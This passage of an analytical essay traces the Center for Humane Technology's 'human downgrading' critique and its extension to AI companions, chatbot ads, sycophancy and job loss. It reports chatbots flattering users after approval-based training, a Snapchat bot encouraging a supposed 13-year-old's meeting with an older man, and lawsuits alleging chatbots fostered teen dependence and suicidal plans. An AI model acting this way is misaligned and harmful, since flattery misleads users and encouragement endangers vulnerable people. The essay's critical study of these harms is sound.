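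In June 2019 Harris tweeted that the world needed a new field of "Society & Technology Interaction". Lilly Irani, an expert in science and technology studies, and Rumman Chowdhury replied in Wired that "we don't need a new discipline", as quoted in UC San Diego's *Dr. Lilly Irani’s Opinion Piece Published in “Wired” Magazine*. They listed existing ones, from sociology to human-computer interaction, where students could already learn about these issues, and blamed a Silicon Valley culture that values technical knowledge above social knowledge. According to Real Life's *The Perfect User*, other critics accused Harris of "Columbizing", or claiming to discover a place where people already live.

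They were right about the tweet. Harris could fairly answer that "human downgrading" is a campaign's name for a group of harms and isn't meant as a new discipline. He was also willing to defer to researchers. One of the senators asked him about seven proposals from Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University. He said he wasn't an expert on all of them and endorsed four, including protection for whistleblowers and published assessments of algorithms' likely impact.

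Still, overlooking earlier work can mean missing its lessons. Maya Indira Ganesh had pointed the Center to some of that work in *The Center for Humane Technology Doesn’t Want Your Attention* (Cyborgology, 2018). She wrote that activists had spent a decade building apps to make governments more accountable and had learned that a tool for encouraging democratic behavior doesn't necessarily scale. A year later, Harris asked his launch audience to imagine that finding common ground was as easy as using Wikipedia.

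### Ownership and profit

Ganesh wrote in February 2018 and Tarnoff and Weigel wrote that May, before the term "human downgrading" existed, so they were criticizing the humane technology movement. At the time, the Center's website offered tips such as charging your phone outside the bedroom. Ganesh pointed out that the site never mentioned "personal data", although companies turn attention into money by collecting it.

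Tarnoff and Weigel objected that a few billionaires own the systems that people's lives depend on, and that better design wouldn't change this. They compared Facebook to nineteenth-century English factory owners, who reached the limits of the working day and then got more work out of each hour. They wanted antitrust action, taxes, and services owned by the public or by users, on the model of the city-owned broadband network in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

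By 2019 much of this no longer applied. Harris was now mocking the gray screens himself, and the agenda went beyond lifestyle tips to target profit, calling for a business model to be abolished. He told the senators that the central problem was the link between profit and how often and how long people use a product. He also wanted to ban Facebook's tools for targeting advertisements at narrow groups, unless someone could guarantee their ethical use.

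The Center's proposed remedy would leave ownership of the platforms unchanged. In its launch document, the Center assigns tasks to product teams, shareholders, venture capitalists and voters, but asks none of them to break up Facebook or buy it out. Regulating a platform like a utility usually leaves a private monopoly in place and limits its earnings. The agenda would even give Apple and Google more power, because the Center asks them to redesign their app stores so that apps compete for trust. Harris thought Apple was very well placed to help, since its business doesn't depend on attention. Ganesh had already objected that Apple locks its customers in.

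The best defense of Harris is that a new owner could keep ranking posts the same way. A Facebook owned by its users would still promote the shouting match if it ranked posts by predicted replies. The Frailest Thing's *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, a blog essay answering Tarnoff and Weigel, adds that most people might be content to trade their data for convenience. But it concedes that Tarnoff and Weigel are "almost certainly right" about the industry's ability to absorb this kind of criticism. Changing the owners may not be enough, but keeping them makes Harris's own remedy harder to achieve, because owners who profit from engagement will fight a fiduciary duty, and the largest companies are best able to fight it.

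### Human nature

Harris told Bye that human instincts are "baked", like hardware, and that technology should therefore fit them. Tarnoff and Weigel think people change along with their tools. They note that the human hand may have evolved to handle stone tools, and that people who once steered by the stars can now program a computer to steer a container ship. If human nature keeps changing, it can't be a stable standard for judging technology, and anyone who claims to know what it is gains the power to tell others how to live. They give the example of an autistic boy who stares at a screen because it lets him tolerate being around people.

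Cherie Lacey, Catherine Caudwell and Alex Beattie, who wrote *The Perfect User* after the launch, apply a similar argument to the talk of a "downgrade". They examined apps that promise to restore self-control. One suggests that users file Kindle, Slack and Spotify under "Essentials", and Facebook, Instagram and YouTube under "Distractions". These categories reflect someone's judgment that an office chat program is essential and a friend's photos are a distraction.

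The Frailest Thing has a good answer to the evolutionary argument. Hands changed over many millennia, so their evolution doesn't help us judge an app today. Anyone who thinks some technologies are bad for people must also have some idea of what is good for them. That includes Tarnoff and Weigel, whose claim that humans are essentially technological is itself a theory of human nature.

This is enough to defend the agenda, which only requires people to keep responding to slot-machine rewards and social approval for the next few decades. Calling the effects "downgrading" also requires a ranking of which losses matter. Handwriting has probably got worse as typing has got faster, and few people would call that a downgrade. Harris could say that attention is different because people need it for almost everything else they want to do. That's plausible, but the autistic boy's case suggests that the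 same habit can harm one person and help another.

### Blaming technology

The Weird Things post attacks the term directly, arguing that people give in to their worst urges and then blame their phones. It says that populism helped bring on the Second World War before anyone had a computer, and that people who fill Facebook with angry posts choose to do so. It calls Harris an "enabler" who gives them an excuse. The post also warns that people who quit social media become less partisan partly because they stop following the news.

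It is a polemic, and it misreads the agenda as a request for fewer notifications. Ganesh made a more careful version of the argument before the term "human downgrading" existed. She called fixing Facebook and Twitter "absolutely essential", but said it wasn't the same as dealing with poverty, xenophobia or weak public institutions. Someone who sees democracy as a design problem may overlook all of those.

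Harris answered the charge that people should simply control themselves by saying that a thousand engineers on the other side of the screen are working against them. That's a fair point, though people can still be responsible for what they post even if a company has manipulated them. The Weird Things post says that companies do try every trick they know, and expresses doubt only about whether the tricks work on most people.

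On politics, Harris was sometimes more moderate than his critics allowed. He said in the launch talk that social media had made vaccine refusal much worse but had not caused all of it. The evidence on polarization fits that kind of claim, since polarization was rising long before social media feeds existed. But in the same talk he said that one thing was driving all of these problems. If technology mostly worsens problems that have other causes, much of the distrust would remain even if he won over all of the thousand people he hoped to persuade.

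## How the argument was carried over to AI

In January 2023, people working at AI companies phoned Harris and Raskin to warn them that a much more capable model was coming and that competition between the companies was out of control. Harris described the calls on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He hadn't been following AI, and he first asked why the people working on AI safety didn't "have this handled already". He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people, turned what they heard into a talk, and moved the Center's work to AI.

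### First and second contact

In their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, because the software that picks the next video is a simple AI aimed at the viewer's brain. They called this software "curation AI". The second contact is with "creation AI", their term for generative models, which write text and make images. They said humanity lost the first encounter because people argued about addiction or misinformation and missed the race for attention behind both.

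In the second contact, companies race to deploy AI. Harris and Raskin reasoned that a technology that confers power starts a race, which ends in tragedy if it isn't coordinated. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years. Snapchat pinned a chatbot to the top of its users' chat lists. When one of the speakers tested it by posing as a 13-year-old going away with a man 18 years older, the chatbot responded with cheerful encouragement.

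This argument is broader and looser than the one about human downgrading, which depended on software tuned for engagement. Harris and Raskin said the second kind of AI is "not even optimizing for anything in particular", and that the harm comes from releasing new abilities into society, such as cloning a voice from three seconds of audio or writing code to break into a server. Those abilities can do harm without anyone spending longer on an app. The claim that carries over from 2019 is that competition makes companies careless, which is plausible but would apply to any dangerous industry.

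The talk also shared some of the problems with numbers in Harris's Senate testimony. It opened by claiming that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which only 162 people answered the question. Harris and Raskin also forecast that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning the side with more computing power would win from then on. Nobody has shown that computing power decided that election or the US midterms of November 2026.

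### From attention to attachment

One idea in the talk was much closer to the 2019 argument. Harris and Raskin predicted a "race to intimacy", won by whichever chatbot has the closest relationship with the user. Daniel Barcay, who now runs the Center, took this up in *Echo Chambers of One*, an episode of the Center's podcast with two MIT researchers. He said companies still want engagement but now compete for people's affection to get it. In a January 2026 newsletter, *Welcome to the Attachment Economy*, the Center named the resulting market. It argued that the attention economy turned people's focus into a commodity and that the attachment economy does the same to their capacity to bond.

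Most of the psychology comes from Zak Stein, founder of the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, whose views appear in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*. Attention is where a person focuses, while attachment is the system that bonds infants to their caregivers and, Stein argues, goes on to shape who a person is. He compares capturing attention to substance abuse, which a detox might help, and capturing attachment to a bad relationship. He therefore thinks friends of someone attached to a chatbot should stay in touch, avoid ultimatums and expect grief. He also thinks the delusions that make headlines are a smaller part of the problem than people who would never get a diagnosis but come to prefer confiding in a machine.

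Stein argues that companion chatbots differ from the imaginary companions children have always had. A teddy bear doesn't talk back, adapt its personality to hold a child's interest or try to convince the child it's real. It helps the child move from being comforted by a parent to comforting themselves, and a healthy child who has to choose between the bear and their mother picks the mother. Companion chatbots, he argues, give adults a comfort object again, and adults then rely on it instead of calming themselves.

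The comparison is persuasive for products sold as friends, especially to children, but less so for ordinary chatbot use. Pattie Maes, one of the MIT researchers, told Barcay that OpenAI had looked at real ChatGPT conversations and found that very few people treat it like a lover or closest friend. A therapist who commented on the Center's article objected that a child with a teddy bear still has a family around them, whereas many people who turn to chatbots had already lost that kind of company. If so, chatbot use is partly a symptom of that loss, and redesigning chatbots won't reverse it.

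### The 2026 program and its vocabulary

The Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the Center's whole argument to AI. It argues that "the same underlying business incentives" connect all the seemingly unrelated harms of AI, which it says threaten relationships, thinking, inner worlds, identity and work. It also repeats the 2019 claim that harms feed one another. In this account, relationships influence thinking, thinking affects work, work builds identity, and so on in a circle, so weakening one strains the rest. The Center offers no test of this circle and offered none for the earlier version.

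A panel of experts in law, technology and philosophy met in April 2026, and its report, the Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, sets out five mandates:

- Prohibit dangerous and deceptive humanlike design.
- Build AI products that prompt people to think instead of thinking for them by default.
- Keep AI from surveilling or steering people's thoughts and emotions.
- Forbid companies to copy or use a person's identity without consent.
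- Build AI to augment human work, not replace it.

All five are based on a "duty of care", a legal and moral obligation to take reasonable steps to keep people safe. That's milder than the fiduciary duty Harris wanted in 2019, which would have made platforms put users' interests first. Under a duty of care, a company can still make its money from engagement if it takes reasonable precautions.

The Center for Humane Technology's AI Roadmap, which accompanies the documentary *The AI Doc*, has seven principles. Several match the mandates. The others call for testing before release, internationally agreed limits, and a wider distribution of power over AI.

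None of these documents uses the phrase "human downgrading". An entry about technology "Downgrading Humans" in the Center's list of press appearances dates from November 2019, but the Center usually calls what AI does to people "erosion". The idea behind "human downgrading" survives, however. Raskin said in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that a long string of technologies, including social media and the internet, had been "encroaching on our humanity" before AI. Harris once argued that the movement needed a single name that everyone would repeat, but the Center has since used several.

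### Who pays for a chatbot

The first premise of the 2019 argument was that companies sell attention to advertisers. That was a poor description of chatbots in 2023, but it's becoming a better one. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October they were running in 83 countries with more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Annualized ad revenue reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure projects a holiday spike over a full year, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion.

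The ads are also moving further into the conversation. In October OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT prepares an answer (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Each extra question gives the company another chance to show one. OpenAI runs ad selection separately from the system that writes replies, but a language model interprets the chat to propose suitable ads (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*). This is uncomfortably close to Harris's priest who sells access to the confession booth. Google may follow, since a job listing points to conversation-based ads in its Gemini chatbot (Dosi, 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*).

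Anthropic still rules out ads in its chatbot Claude, although Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that its stock market listing and heavy spending commitments could test that policy. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Sostav's *Anthropic не планирует зарабатывать на рекламе* (2026). Even at the Cyber Monday rate, ChatGPT's ads would earn about $1.5 billion in six months, so AI companies can make a lot of money without selling attention.

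A company that sells subscriptions has little reason to want people to spend more hours using its product, but it still has good reason to want them to be too attached to cancel. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each conversation costs the company five cents to run (the numbers are invented). Someone who has 30 conversations a month brings in $18.50 after costs, and someone who has 300 brings in $5, so the light user is more profitable in any given month. But if the light user cancels after six months and the heavy user is too attached to leave for three years, the company makes $111 from the first and $180 from the second.

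In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users had grown fond of, with GPT-5. Users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. The Center's shift in focus from attention to attachment makes good sense for a subscription business like this.

The argument fits much less well when the product is automated labor. An employer who buys AI to process insurance claims wants the claims processed, and pays for any time its staff spend chatting with the software. The Center's essay describes the AI companies' motives as engagement, dependency and market dominance, but only the last clearly applies here.

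### Flattery, dependence and lost skills

The second premise, that optimizing for what people respond to ends up exploiting their weaknesses, carries over best. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users were soon posting examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Training makes a model more likely to give answers people approve of, and people approve of being told they're right, so a model can learn to flatter without anyone at the company intending it. However, OpenAI reversed the change within days, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that competition forces companies to flatter.

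In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. This is almost exactly the gap Harris described between what works on people and what is good for them. However, the experiments measured people's intentions after short exchanges, not how their friendships turned out.

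In *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harm in ordinary use by using software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand. The rate was higher when people discussed their relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favorably, which again suggests that training on user approval is a bad idea. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

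The evidence that chatbots make people lonely or dependent is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the largest experiment. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or with a chatbot that had a neutral or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less with other people.

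That last result got a lot of attention, but the researchers didn't assign how much each person used the chatbot, and lonely people may just use it more. The experiment also can't show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than having none, because every participant had one. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that participants received $100 for finishing, which makes them different from people who seek out a chatbot because they have nobody to call.

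*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) does have a comparison group without AI. Its 183 participants spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives. But people who saw it as more humanlike reported more effect on their relationships, which gives the Center's first mandate some support. Ten minutes a day is also little compared with the hours that worry Stein.

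Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. Personality, social network size and problematic use were better predictors. Time spent is a bad measure of harm for companion chatbots too, as Harris said about social media in 2019.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The study was small, and it tested whether people learned a new skill, not whether they lost one they already had. Design may matter a lot. Pat Pataranutaporn, the other MIT researcher on the Center's podcast, described an experiment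 in which people spotted bad arguments better when AI asked them questions than when it always gave them the right answer. That's encouraging for the second mandate, though a product that makes people work harder may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Lawsuits and objections

The most serious allegations are in lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that Character.AI's companion chatbot had drawn him into a harmful dependence. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, without a ruling on what caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal plans. OpenAI denies responsibility. The Center gave the families' side expert advice in both cases, so it isn't a neutral source on them.

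The Center for Humane Technology reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the alarm over "AI psychosis" a "moral panic". He has a point about the headlines, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and many of them would have a mental health crisis in any given year without it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this, but they make it hard to dismiss the subject as a handful of edge cases.

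Some lonely people also seem to benefit from companion chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that it kept doing so over a week. A week is too short to rule out Stein's fear that chatbots will slowly replace friends. Still, a ban on humanlike design would take some of this benefit away from lonely people, and the Center rarely acknowledges that drawback.

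Stein's explanation of the delusions is the weakest part of the case. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. Stein uses the term for how people infer one another's thoughts and check those inferences. He argues that a chatbot has no inner life to check against, so hours of trying could disrupt this system and bring on psychosis-like states in people who have never had them. The Center calls this a hypothesis and cites no test of it. Novel readers also spend hours modeling the minds of people who don't exist, generally without harm, though perhaps chatbots are different because they reply. Researchers could test the hypothesis by assigning people to humanlike or plainly mechanical chatbots for long periods and then measuring how well they judge other people's intentions. The MIT and OpenAI experiment varied how engaging the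 chatbot's voice was, but its main outcomes were loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use.

### Jobs and loss of control

Harris's 2019 argument was about machines overtaking human weaknesses, but his later warnings about AI are also about machines overtaking human strengths. A model exploits a weakness when it flatters someone into dropping their friends. An accountant's skill is a strength, and if a model does the work better and more cheaply, the accountant loses the job however self-disciplined they are.

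Harris told The Great Simplification that businesses will pay a handful of AI companies instead of their employees, so wealth will concentrate in those companies while people have less to spend. He had warned earlier in the year of a worldwide jobs collapse by 2027, Angelo (2026) reported in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*. No such collapse had occurred by December 2026. On the podcast, Harris said Stanford research showed a 16 percent "job loss" in entry-level work exposed to AI. The researchers had actually found a decline for young workers in exposed jobs relative to their peers, which isn't a count of lost jobs, and overall employment kept growing. Their finding supports the worry about young workers, but the predicted collapse was a guess.

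Loss of control depends even less on human weakness. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI in Society* attributes the danger to how companies make AI systems. They train these systems with rewards and punishments instead of programming in clear goals, and nobody can inspect the result to guarantee how it will behave. Such a system could cause a disaster in a power grid even if none of its users were too attached to it.

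The Center can reply that companies racing for market dominance cause all of this. That may well be true, but it's a much more general cause than the one Harris and Raskin proposed in 2019, and it doesn't lead to a common remedy. A ban on humanlike chatbots would do nothing for the accountant, nor would an international limit on dangerous AI help a lonely teenager. The Center has partly accepted this in practice, since *AI in Society* sorts the problem into five domains with different effects. Its working group is also looking beyond incentives. In the Center's *Announcing the "Preserving What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI" Working Group*, its strategy director, Camille Carlton, describes regulating companies as "just one part of the equation" and also calls for new rights. One reader replied that rights would only constrain companies without changing their incentives. Harris used to make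 the same objection to gray phone screens.
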